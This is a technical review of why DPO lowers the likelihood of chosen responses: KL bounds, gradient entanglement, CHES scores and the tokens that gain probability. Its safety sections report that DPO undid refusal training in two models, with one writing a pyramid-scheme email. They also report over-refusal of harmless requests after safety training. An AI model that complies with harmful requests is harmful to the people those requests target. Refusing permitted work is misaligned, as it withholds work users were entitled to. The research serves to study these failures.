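They tested the idea by training Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without SFT beforehand. With SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the chosen responses' implicit reward stayed above zero.

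A slightly more general formula covers both runs. Let D be the actual distribution of the chosen responses. Then

average change in log π(y+ | x) = KL(D ‖ π_ref) − KL(D ‖ π)

The first term measures how badly the reference model fits the chosen responses, and the second measures how badly the trained model fits them. The average can therefore rise by at most the first term. SFT on the chosen responses removes most of this room for improvement before DPO begins. That would also explain why the fall is steeper when SFT lasts longer, a pattern Ren and Sutherland confirmed in their own runs.

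The argument applies to any model that has moved away from such a reference model, including one trained with PPO. So after SFT on the chosen responses, some fall in their average log-likelihood isn't evidence that DPO has malfunctioned. But the formula gives only an upper bound. It doesn't predict whether the fall will be 2 nats or 200, or which responses will gain, and it doesn't explain a fall where the bound is high.

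Razin and colleagues observed such falls when they trained models on one prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, and single-token responses such as "Yes" and "No". In their main experiment, which included SFT, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen token by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. For Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", it fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average at its lowest point. They got similar results with base models without SFT, so displacement doesn't require prior SFT, though SFT can make it more likely.

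The chosen responses also became less likely in the larger runs, although neither group had fitted its reference model to the chosen responses of the preference data. Yang and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on a separate chat dataset, UltraChat, and Pipano and colleagues started directly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pipano and colleagues used the same summarisation task on which Rafailov and colleagues saw no such drop in likelihood without SFT, though the models and training settings differed.

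Pipano and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the drop that doesn't involve SFT. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective covers every possible response, but they prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under this objective, the best model gives each recorded response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, a drop of at least one nat in log-probability, provided that some unrecorded response has at least as high a reward. This condition is mild when a prompt has two recorded responses and countless possible ones.

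Since the two objectives lead to the same loss, a low DPO loss doesn't show which one training has solved. The proof shows that DPO permits the fall in likelihood. It covers optimal solutions, as Pipano and colleagues acknowledge, but not the path that gradient descent takes in practice.

### Preferences that spread probability out

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chosen response becomes less likely because broad preferences require the model to spread its probability more widely. The paper divides each response's probability after training by its probability under the reference model, then rescales these ratios to add up to one. In the result, called the differential information distribution, the responses whose probabilities grew by the largest factors have the largest shares.

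Won and colleagues expect the effect of training to depend on the entropy of this distribution, which measures how spread out it is. If the entropy is lower than that of the reference model, they expect training to have concentrated probability on responses the model already favoured. If it is higher, they expect training to have flattened the model's distribution, which would make chosen responses less probable because they usually lie near the reference model's peaks. They think general instruction-following has this flattening effect because it combines many aims, such as style, helpfulness and safety, so they see the fall in probability as part of learning the task.

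In experiments that trained Mistral 7B on two instruction-following datasets, the preference distribution had a higher estimated entropy than the reference model. On UltraFeedback, its entropy ranged from 464 to 696 nats, depending on beta, compared with 375 for the reference model. On Magpie-Pro, it ranged from 694 to 882, compared with 418. The chosen responses' log-likelihood fell during DPO on both datasets, as the account predicts.

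Won and colleagues then built a variant, DPO-PG, that raises the chosen response's log-likelihood while lowering the rejected one's or holding it steady. Its mixed results suggest that the fall in the chosen response's log-likelihood under DPO is not merely a defect. DPO-PG did better than DPO on eight question-answering benchmarks but worse on general instructions. With Magpie-Pro as training data, DPO-PG scored 1130 on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, while DPO scored between 1142 and 1147 at different values of beta. The evidence from Arena-Hard, another such test, was less clear, because DPO-PG's win rate of 19.6% lies within DPO's range of 18.5% to 23.4%.

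These results are better evidence that preventing the fall has a drawback than that entropy explains it. Won and colleagues give a qualitative argument linking entropy to flattening, but it can fail in small cases. Suppose a reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training changes them to 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. This sharpens the distribution, but the rescaled ratios are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, with an entropy of 1.04 nats, which is higher than the reference model's 0.90. A model that barely changes has nearly equal ratios, and so a very high entropy by this measure, whether training sharpened or flattened its distribution.

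The account is also hard to reconcile with the greedy curve. Ren and Sutherland found that the most likely tokens along the chosen responses gained 50 nats, so the predictions there became sharper. The two groups used different models, and a model could in principle become more confident on the dataset's text while its own answers become more varied. Won and colleagues' entropy estimates describe the change from the reference model to the trained one, so measuring the entropy of the trained model's own answers would test the flattening more directly.

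## Why the chosen response falls: shared parameters and similar responses

The KL bound limits how far the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses can rise, but it doesn't explain why a particular chosen response becomes less likely. Every DPO update on a pair pushes up the log-likelihood of its chosen response. If that log-likelihood falls anyway, the downward push on the rejected response or the pushes from other pairs must outweigh the upward push.

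### Gradient entanglement

Let g+ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights, and g− the same gradient for the rejected response. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the weights by C·(g+ − g−), where C is the step size times β·σ(−margin). For a small step, any log-likelihood changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights. (An inner product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) So

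change in log π(y+ | x) ≈ C·(‖g+‖² − g+·g−)

change in log π(y− | x) ≈ C·(g+·g− − ‖g−‖²)

where ‖g+‖² is the inner product of g+ with itself, which is its squared length. The chosen response becomes less likely whenever g+·g− is greater than ‖g+‖².

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement, because the change in each response depends on the other's gradient. The margin grows regardless. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C·‖g+ − g−‖², which can't be negative. With C set to 1, three cases are possible:

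| Length of g+ | Length of g− | Cosine of the angle between them | Chosen changes by | Rejected changes by | Gap grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −3.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | +3.6 | +1.4 | 2.2 |

To first order, the chosen response falls when the cosine between g+ and g− exceeds the length of g+ divided by the length of g−. A cosine is never more than 1, so this can happen only if the chosen response's gradient is shorter than the rejected one's. Yuan and colleagues often found that it was. In their runs on the TL;DR summaries, the cosine was roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.85, the chosen response falls once g+ is less than 85% as long as g−.

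SFT on the chosen responses would tend to shorten g+, because the upward push on a token weakens as its probability approaches 1. That would fit Ren and Sutherland's finding that longer SFT makes the later fall steeper, although this is an inference from the formula, not something they measured.

For the TL;DR runs, Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one epoch without prior SFT, and scored summaries from the evaluation set. They report that the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods both tend to fall under DPO, as they did with Llama. With Mistral, both rose overall, especially towards the end. This is the last case in the table. Its risk is that rejected answers become more likely even as the margin grows, which is a problem if training is meant to stop the model from writing them.

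### Other margin losses

Other preference losses also push the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but not always with equal strength. Suppose a step adds a·g+ to the weights and subtracts b·g−. Then

the chosen response rises when g+·g− < (a/b)·‖g+‖²

the rejected response falls when g+·g− < (b/a)·‖g−‖²

Raising a/b makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall. Yuan and colleagues worked out this ratio for a range of losses and plotted the TL;DR curves for most of them:

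| Loss | Ratio a/b | Log-likelihoods during training |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Both tend to fall |
| R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to the margin | 1 | Both tend to fall |
| SimPO and IPO, using per-token averages | Rejected length ÷ chosen length | Both averages fall |
| CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, which add an SFT term for the chosen response | Higher than without the term | Chosen rises |
| SPPO, which gives each response its own target | Above 1 | Chosen rises, rejected falls |

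An SFT term can greatly increase a/b, the ratio of the chosen push to the rejected push. At the start of a DPO run with a beta of 0.1, both pushes have a strength of 0.05. An SFT term with a weight of 1 raises the chosen push to 1.05, so a/b rises from 1 to 21. The ratio rises further as the margin grows and the DPO pushes weaken.

The curves agree with the conditions, but the test isn't very demanding. A term that directly raises the chosen response's log-likelihood should raise it under almost any theory. The ratio alone also doesn't determine the direction of either curve, which depends on the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them as well. For example, the rejected response's log-likelihood fell under SPPO even though SPPO's ratio makes that harder.

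### A model with free logits

The condition doesn't explain why the two gradients would point in similar directions. One way to find out is to imagine a model whose contexts share no parameters. Each context, meaning a prompt plus the text so far, has its own row of logits in a table, and training changes each logit separately. For a single preference pair, the two pushes cancel over the shared opening words, as before, and at the first difference only the logits of the two differing tokens move. After that, the chosen response's contexts never occur in the rejected response, so only the upward pushes act on them.

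At the point of divergence, the gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is its one-hot vector minus p, and the update is the chosen token's one-hot vector minus the rejected token's. Their inner product is

1 − p(y+) + p(y−)

where y+ and y− stand for the two tokens at that position. A softmax probability is always below 1, so this number is always positive. The later tokens of the chosen response can only add to it, because each contributes the squared length of its own gradient. A single pair therefore never lowers its own chosen response in this model. This is true even of large steps, since in every context where the update has any effect on the chosen response, the chosen token's logit is the only one that rises.

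In the earlier four-token example, preferring token 2 to token 4 gives 1 − 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.81, and token 2's probability rose. Pushing token 4 down by itself had lowered token 2's probability, so an explanation based only on the negative gradient would have predicted the wrong direction.

Razin and colleagues analyse the simple softmax model that Ren and Sutherland used to study the squeezing effect. They prove that with one prompt and single-token responses, the chosen token's log-probability grows at a rate proportional to 1 − p(y+) + p(y−), so it can't fall. Ren and Sutherland had suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement, but Razin and colleagues reply that in this model the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeezing.

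The chosen response's log-likelihood can fall only if there is a negative gradient, g−. Without it, the first-order change in that log-likelihood is C·‖g+‖², which is never negative. For a single pair, the model must also share parameters, either between tokens in the same context or between different contexts.

Squeezing can still affect the chosen response, but only through shared weights. After the first token where the two responses differ, training pushes down the rejected tokens without pushing up chosen tokens in the same contexts. This can squeeze probability, but if each context's logits could change independently, it would only change how the model continues the rejected response. Sharing just the last layer can be enough to carry the effect to the chosen response if the responses have several tokens, because that layer produces the logits for all of them. The proof by Razin and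 colleagues doesn't cover that case.

### Shared words and edit distance

*Smaug* (Pal et al.) proposed that displacement comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes would turn one response into the other. For example, two worked solutions to a maths problem might differ in a single digit. This seems odd at first, since DPO has no reason to raise or lower the probability of the parts that the two responses share.

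The fall comes from the tokens after the point where the two responses differ, because the model predicts them from different contexts. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that differs in one token and then continues identically. Following Pal and colleagues, they assume that the model gives each shared token at least as much probability after the chosen opening as after the rejected one, and every other token at most as much. They call this a model with learnable logits, but it differs from the free-logit model above because, in their proof, the gradient from the rejected response acts on the same logits that the chosen response uses at that position. The two contexts therefore share parameters completely.

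Suppose a shared token has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen opening and 0.5 after the rejected one, and a single alternative has the rest. The chosen response pushes the shared token's logit up by 0.1 and the alternative's down by 0.1. The rejected response pushes them by 0.5 in the opposite directions. The net push is 0.4 against the shared token, and the chosen response's log-likelihood changes by

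0.1 × (−0.4) + (−0.1) × 0.4 = −0.08

times the step size. The token that differs still helps. If the two alternatives at that position start out equally likely, it contributes +1. Twelve shared tokens after it would leave the chosen response slightly ahead, and a thirteenth would turn the total negative.

The words that two responses share before they differ can also affect the chosen response's probability. The direct updates from these shared words cancel, but the update from the differing token also changes the weights that predict them. Yuan and colleagues show that in a model with a shared last layer, a long common opening makes it more likely that the probabilities of both responses will rise or fall together.

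They tested these ideas by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. The wording varied:

| Chosen response, with "Negative" in the rejected one | Chosen log-likelihood under DPO |
|---|---|
| Positive. | Rose |
| Positive sentiment. | Fell |
| Positive sentiment based on my judgement. | Fell further |

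In the one-word version, the cosine between the two gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. In the longer versions it was positive, and higher for the longer suffix. At the level of individual tokens, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for identical words were much more similar, with cosines close to 1 for some of them.

All of this fits the proposed mechanism except for one result. The chosen response fell in both longer versions, even though the measured g+·g− never exceeded ‖g+‖², as the mechanism requires for a fall. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that the first-order approximation was too loose. The mismatch could also arise because the condition describes one pair and plain gradient descent, whereas a real run combines updates from many pairs, usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient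 for each weight. The experiment supports the claim that shared suffixes make things worse, but the inequality didn't predict when the fall would occur.

### Token unembeddings

In their experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a model on one prompt with single-token responses and saw the chosen token's probability collapse. Shared suffixes can't explain this, because the responses have no suffix and there is only one context. The tokens do share the vector from which the model computes their logits.

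A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding W_z, which is the same in every context. The logit of z is the inner product of W_z and h, so changing h changes the logits of all tokens at once.

To make the mathematics tractable, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding of each context as a set of free parameters that training can change directly, alongside the unembeddings. This is the unconstrained features model. It leaves out the network that produces h, along with any sharing between contexts inside that network. They also assume infinitely small steps. For a pair of single tokens, their derivation gives

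rate of change of log π(y+ | x) ∝ (1 − p(y+) + p(y−))·‖h‖² + (W_y+ − W̄)·(W_y+ − W_y−)

where W̄ is the average of all the unembeddings, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The part with ‖h‖² comes from training the unembeddings, and it is the same protective term as before. The rest comes from training h, which moves in the direction W_y+ − W_y−. If other likely tokens have unembeddings that point further in this direction than the chosen token's does, they gain more from the move, and the chosen token can lose.

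A small example shows how this happens. Let h be (1, 0), and let three tokens have equal probability. DPO prefers A to B, and C is a bystander:

| Token | Unembedding | Logit change from training the unembeddings | Logit change from training h | Total | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | +2 | −0.67 |
| B, rejected | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3.67 |
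| C, bystander | (0, 7) | 0 | +7 | +7 | +4.33 |

The changes are rates, so they apply to very small steps. The last column is each total minus the average logit change of 2.67. Both parts of the update raise A's logit, but A becomes less likely because C's logit rises faster. The squeezing effect doesn't contribute here because no token starts out more likely than the others.

Razin and colleagues name two causes of the fall in the chosen response's likelihood. One is a large inner product between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens, which they interpret as similarity between the two. The other is that the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with W_y+ − W_y−, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, this difference may have little to do with the chosen token's own direction. This is how they explain why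 training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

The raw inner product is an unreliable measure of similarity, though. Adding the vector (2, 0) to all three unembeddings in the example would raise every logit by 2 and leave the probabilities and rates of change the same, but it would raise the inner product of A's and B's unembeddings from 0 to 4. The full formula is unaffected because it contains only differences between unembeddings. So the direction of the change should be read from the whole formula, since a single term may give the wrong one.

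### Hidden embeddings and the CHES score

With longer responses, the unembeddings also connect different contexts. An update that changes W to make a token less likely in one context changes its logit in every other context, in proportion to the inner product of the two hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues show that the rate of change of the chosen response's log-likelihood then contains two further sums, apart from the unembedding terms:

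Σ α(k, l)·(h+_k · h+_l) − Σ α(k, l)·(h+_k · h−_l)

Here h+_k is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the chosen response's k-th token, and h−_l is the corresponding embedding for the rejected response's l-th token. The sum on the left covers all pairs of positions within the chosen response, and the sum on the right covers all pairs with one position in each response. Each position has a vector equal to its one-hot vector minus p, and the coefficient α is the inner product of the two positions' vectors, so it lies between −2 and 2. This is a special case of Ren and Sutherland's kernel formula, in which the hidden embeddings determine the similarity and α combines the other two factors.

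Across the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, the coefficients were mostly positive. They therefore set all of them to 1 and reversed the signs, so that a higher number means a stronger push down. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = H+·H− − ‖H+‖², where H+ = Σ h+_k and H− = Σ h−_l

If H+ is (3, 1) and H− is (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7. If H− is (1, 2), it is 5 − 10 = −5. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

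Setting the coefficients to 1 is a drastic simplification. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.98 has almost no gradient, so its true coefficients are close to zero, but the score counts it as much as a token that the model gives a low probability. Experiments are needed to test whether the score is still useful.

### Testing the score

Razin and colleagues used OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B to calculate the score for every pair in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another set of compared answers. For each model and dataset, they ranked the pairs by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They ran DPO on each subset separately and measured how the average log-likelihood of its chosen responses changed. For UltraFeedback, they averaged each result over three runs.

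For all three models on UltraFeedback, each step up in score percentile came with a lower final log-likelihood for the chosen responses, relative to the start of training. Chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring subset and much less likely in the highest-scoring one. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

They repeated the procedure with two rival measures. One was edit distance adjusted for length, following Pal and colleagues, and the other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings, which seems a natural way to compare whole answers. Neither predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost all of the subsets these measures produced, and the few decreases were small.

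This is strong evidence against edit distance as a general explanation, although it doesn't contradict the sentiment experiment. In that experiment, the two responses in each pair differed by only one word, and only the suffix length changed. Ordinary preference data contain few such pairs, and two answers that share few words can still produce similar hidden embeddings. The results also suggest that in short runs on a few hundred pairs, displacement comes mainly from a minority of pairs that the CHES score can identify.

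Response length complicates this interpretation. In high-scoring pairs the rejected response is often the longer one, and in low-scoring pairs it is often the shorter one. Razin and colleagues trace this to the embeddings of current models, which tend to point in broadly the same direction. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings from different responses were positive. If all of them were equal to 1, the score would depend on length alone:

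CHES = chosen length × (rejected length − chosen length)

A 100-token chosen response paired with a 150-token rejected one would score 5,000, and with the lengths swapped the score would be −7,500.

Length could be a real cause, since a longer response contributes more tokens to its gradient, which will often make g− longer than g+. But the comparison had no baseline that ranked pairs by length alone, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the content of the embeddings. Razin and colleagues also define a version that replaces the sums H+ and H− with averages over tokens, and use it to filter data in their refusal experiments. A percentile test of that version would separate similarity from length more clearly.

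### Other pairs in the dataset

Up to this point the theory has covered a single pair, but Razin and colleagues cite an observation by Tajwar and colleagues that displacement gets worse with more training samples. To see why it might, they derive the effect of one pair on the chosen response to another prompt, again for single-token responses. Suppose the other pair prefers token u to token v. Its contribution to the change in log π(y+ | x) is a positive factor times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings times

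α = (1 if y+ is u) − (1 if y+ is v) + p(v | x) − p(u | x)

In one set of statements that they checked with three models, all the inner products between prompts were positive. The sign of α then decides whether the other pair helps or hurts. Suppose the chosen answer to x is "Yes", and the model currently gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "No" 0.10, "Sure" 0.10 and "Never" 0.01:

| Preference on the other prompt | α | Effect on "Yes" as the answer to x |
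|---|---|---|
| "Yes" over "No" | +0.50 | Raises it |
| "No" over "Yes" | −0.50 | Lowers it |
| "Sure" over "Never" | −0.09 | Lowers it slightly |

A pair with the opposite preference lowers the chosen response, as expected. The pair in the last row also lowers it, although nothing in that pair conflicts with answering "Yes" to x. Training on it raises "Sure" and lowers "Never" in every similar context. Because "Sure" was the more likely of the two, their combined probability rises, which leaves less for other tokens, including "Yes". Each such effect is small, but a dataset may contain thousands of them.

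The same formula implies an exception to the free-logit result when two pairs have the same prompt. Both pairs act on the same row of logits, so one can lower the probability of the other's chosen response even when different contexts share no parameters. Datasets that draw several pairs from a set of ranked answers to each prompt could cause some displacement this way.

However, conflicting pairs don't always make the chosen response less likely. In the sentiment experiment, every tweet whose chosen label was "Positive" conflicted with every tweet whose chosen label was "Negative", but in the one-word version the chosen responses still became more likely.

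## Where the lost probability goes, and when it does harm

Other responses gain whatever probability the chosen and rejected responses lose. When these two responses are full-length answers, their probability is almost zero to begin with. A response at −100 nats has a probability of about 4 × 10^−44, and a fall to −120 frees less than that. The fall matters because the same updates also lower the probability of many similar answers, as Ren and Sutherland saw with their rephrasings, and together those answers can make up a large share of what the model writes.

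### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as preferable as the chosen one. They call it catastrophic if the gainers are substantially worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Suppose a model's answers to a prompt fall into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Before training | After, benign case | After, catastrophic case |
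|---|---|---|---|
| Like the chosen response | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Like the rejected response | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Other good answers | 20% | 55% | 20% |
| Other bad answers | 20% | 20% | 55% |

Good answers' share of the total probability rises from 50% to 75% in the benign case and falls to 40% in the catastrophic one. The DPO loss and the log-likelihood curves could be identical in both cases, since they depend only on the recorded pair.

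To tell harmful cases from harmless ones, we have to judge the answers that gained probability. This is hard for open-ended requests, where answers differ in many ways, so Razin and colleagues ran their tests on one-word answers and refusals, which are easy to judge.

### Which tokens gain

For a pair of single-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove a result about the bystanders, meaning every token z other than the chosen and rejected ones. It holds in their unconstrained features model:

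rate of change of log π(z | x) = positive factor × W_z·(W_y+ − W_y−) + a term shared by all bystanders

Training changes a bystander token z's logit only by moving the hidden embedding h in the direction W_y+ − W_y−, so the change depends on the inner product of W_z with that direction. The softmax denominator also changes, which shifts every token's log-probability by the same amount. Bystanders with the largest inner products gain probability if their logit increase outweighs this shared shift.

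To see how this can favour an opposite meaning, imagine unembeddings with two coordinates, one for how negative an answer is and one for how plain it is. Let "No" be (2, 1) and "Never" be (3, −1). Preferring "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (−1, 2):

| Bystander | Unembedding | Inner product with (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| "Absolutely" | (−3, −1) | 1 |
| "no" in lower case | (2, 0.8) | −0.4 |

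The subtraction removes most of the negativity that the two words share. "Never" is the more negative of the two, so the remaining direction points slightly away from negation, and "Yes" is both plain and not negative. If the pair were "Yes" over "No", the direction would be (−4, 0), which is only the difference in meaning, so lower-case "yes" would rank high and "Never" very low.

In real models, Razin and colleagues split W_y+ − W_y− into a part parallel to the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six model and token combinations they measured. For Gemma-2B trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the parallel part 0.16. A long perpendicular part allows tokens unrelated to the chosen one to gain probability, but its relative length doesn't predict when they will. For Llama-3-8B, it was 45%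 longer than the parallel part with "Yes" over "No", where the tokens that gained probability were harmless variants of "yes". It was only 6% longer with "Sure" over "Yes", where some of the tokens that gained had a different meaning. Like the raw inner product of the two unembeddings, the split also changes if the same vector is added to every unembedding, whereas the ranking in the theorem doesn't.

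### Preferring "No" to "Never"

The single-token tests used statements from the Persona dataset about whether the ends justify the means. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 1,000 of these statements. Statements that fit the ends-justify-means trait were given a label drawn at random from four negative or hesitant words, and the rest were given one drawn from five affirmative words. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this with ten prompts. They discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step, so that unstable optimisation couldn't explain the results.

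When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. These figures are the largest drop between any two steps, averaged over runs, and not the values at the start and end. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight of the retained runs. The other two models trained on words of similar meaning showed this much less often:

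| Model and preference | Largest fall of the chosen token | Different meanings among the top three gainers at step 5 | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" in 8 of 8 runs | None |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" in 2 of 10 runs, "Yeah" in 1 | None |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" in 1 of 5 runs each | None |

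By step 25, most of OLMo's probability had moved to "no" with a space in front of it, which the vocabulary treats as a separate token from the chosen "No". At step 100, two such variants had gained 0.40 and 0.44. The reversal of meaning was large but temporary, and the shift that remained at the end was benign. This is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary DPO run trains on each pair once or a few times and may stop well before any such recovery.

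The preliminary fine-tuning also seems to matter. Without it, the probability of "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 in OLMo-1B, and Razin and colleagues list no tokens with a different meaning that gained probability in that model or in Llama-3-8B. In Gemma-2B, however, "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most at step 5 in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40.

### Training a model to refuse

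Razin and colleagues then tested whether the same effect could undo a model's safety training. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used about 370 of them to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests.

Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model picked the winner, though picking at random gave similar results. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training data ranked one refusal above another.

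After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. With a batch size of 32, one epoch is only about a dozen updates. In one example, Llama had written two short refusals when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training it wrote the email. The data didn't reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the change.

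The checkpoint being trained had written the pairs, so they were on-policy in the looser sense. Displacement can therefore do harm without off-policy data. On-policy data may not help here because an update that pushes down a likely response spreads its probability over the alternatives, and for an unsafe prompt the main alternative to refusing is complying.

Razin and colleagues also trained on each type of same-label pair separately, and found that pairs of two non-refusals lowered the refusal rate, as pairs of two refusals did. In the non-refusal pairs, the chosen response was a harmful answer. Its likelihood fell, but refusals didn't become more likely, so the probability must have gone mostly to other non-refusals. Probability leaving a chosen refusal therefore doesn't explain this case.

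### Three corrections

Razin and colleagues tried three ways of preventing the damage. The first added an SFT term to the loss. The second replaced the models' own answers with "gold" ones, written by a range of other models and labelled by people, so that every pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept the original loss and data source but trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

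| Training | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Gemma | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose by more than with the SFT term |

The filtered run best shows how likelihood curves can mislead. Its chosen responses still lost 46 and 28 nats, but the models refused more often than before. With the SFT term, the chosen responses gained likelihood but the refusal rate improved less, so anyone choosing between the two runs by chosen log-likelihood would have picked the worse one.

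The filter appears to work by selecting pairs that concern refusing, since pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to score lower than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. But the filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, which fit into a single batch, so that model got far less training. None of the four conditions used a random subset of the same size. A shorter run might explain why there was less damage, though it wouldn't by itself explain why refusals became more common. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more brought the damage back. The gold runs were also confounded, because their learning rate was a fifth of the one used on the original pairs.

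*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) gives some independent support for choosing distinct pairs. In its safety experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO did better with 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs than with the larger set of original preferences. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards comparisons that may contain useful information.

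### Later safety experiments

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the two-refusals experiment on a larger model. Chen and colleagues still illustrate the harm with the original Gemma-2B example. So the evidence for this failure comes from two models of up to 8 billion parameters and a few hundred prompts.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested safety training more broadly and got a different result. They started from the base versions of eight model families, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on general instructions, and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers compared for safety. The chosen responses lost likelihood in the run they plot, on Gemma-2. Across the models, DPO greatly reduced the share of malicious prompts that got an unsafe answer, but the models also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers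 in general. Displacement here accompanied too much refusal, whereas Razin and colleagues had seen too little. Both groups trained for safety with the same loss, so the direction of the harm must depend on the data and the starting model. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute the side effects to drift from the reference model, which fits their results, but safety data can also teach over-refusal directly.

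Distinct pairs aren't sufficient either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, each training pair contrasted a good refusal with the harmful answer the model had actually given. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but in a small test the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The paper's explanation is that the margin compares two complete stored texts, whereas behaviour depends on which token the model writes first when it generates freely. Training can greatly raise a refusal's probability relative to the harmful answer's and still leave the refusal the less likely way to begin.

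### Responses outside the preference data

Most possible responses appear in no preference pair, and the DPO loss contains no term for them. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show what this permits with three possible responses and a single pair that prefers A to B:

| | A, chosen | B, rejected | C, not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
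| One solution that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the probabilities of A and B after training, the DPO loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β). It reaches its minimum of zero whenever b is zero, however small a is, so the remaining probability can go to C without increasing the loss. PPO's solution can't put any probability on C, because the best model under the RLHF objective only rescales C's reference probability, which is zero.

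The example shows which solutions are allowed, not which one training finds. If each logit could change independently, A would end up with nearly all the probability, so C can reach 0.9 only if shared weights or something else raises it. PPO prevents this outcome only because C starts at exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If C started at 0.001 and the reward model badly overrated it, PPO could raise it too.

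Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a synthetic task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes on uncovered responses, but PPO still gave them low probability and found the best response to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty. PPO samples from the current model, so it samples a response more often as that response becomes more probable, and each time the penalty lowers the reward according to how far the probability has risen above the reference model's. DPO never samples the response, so its loss doesn't penalize the rise.

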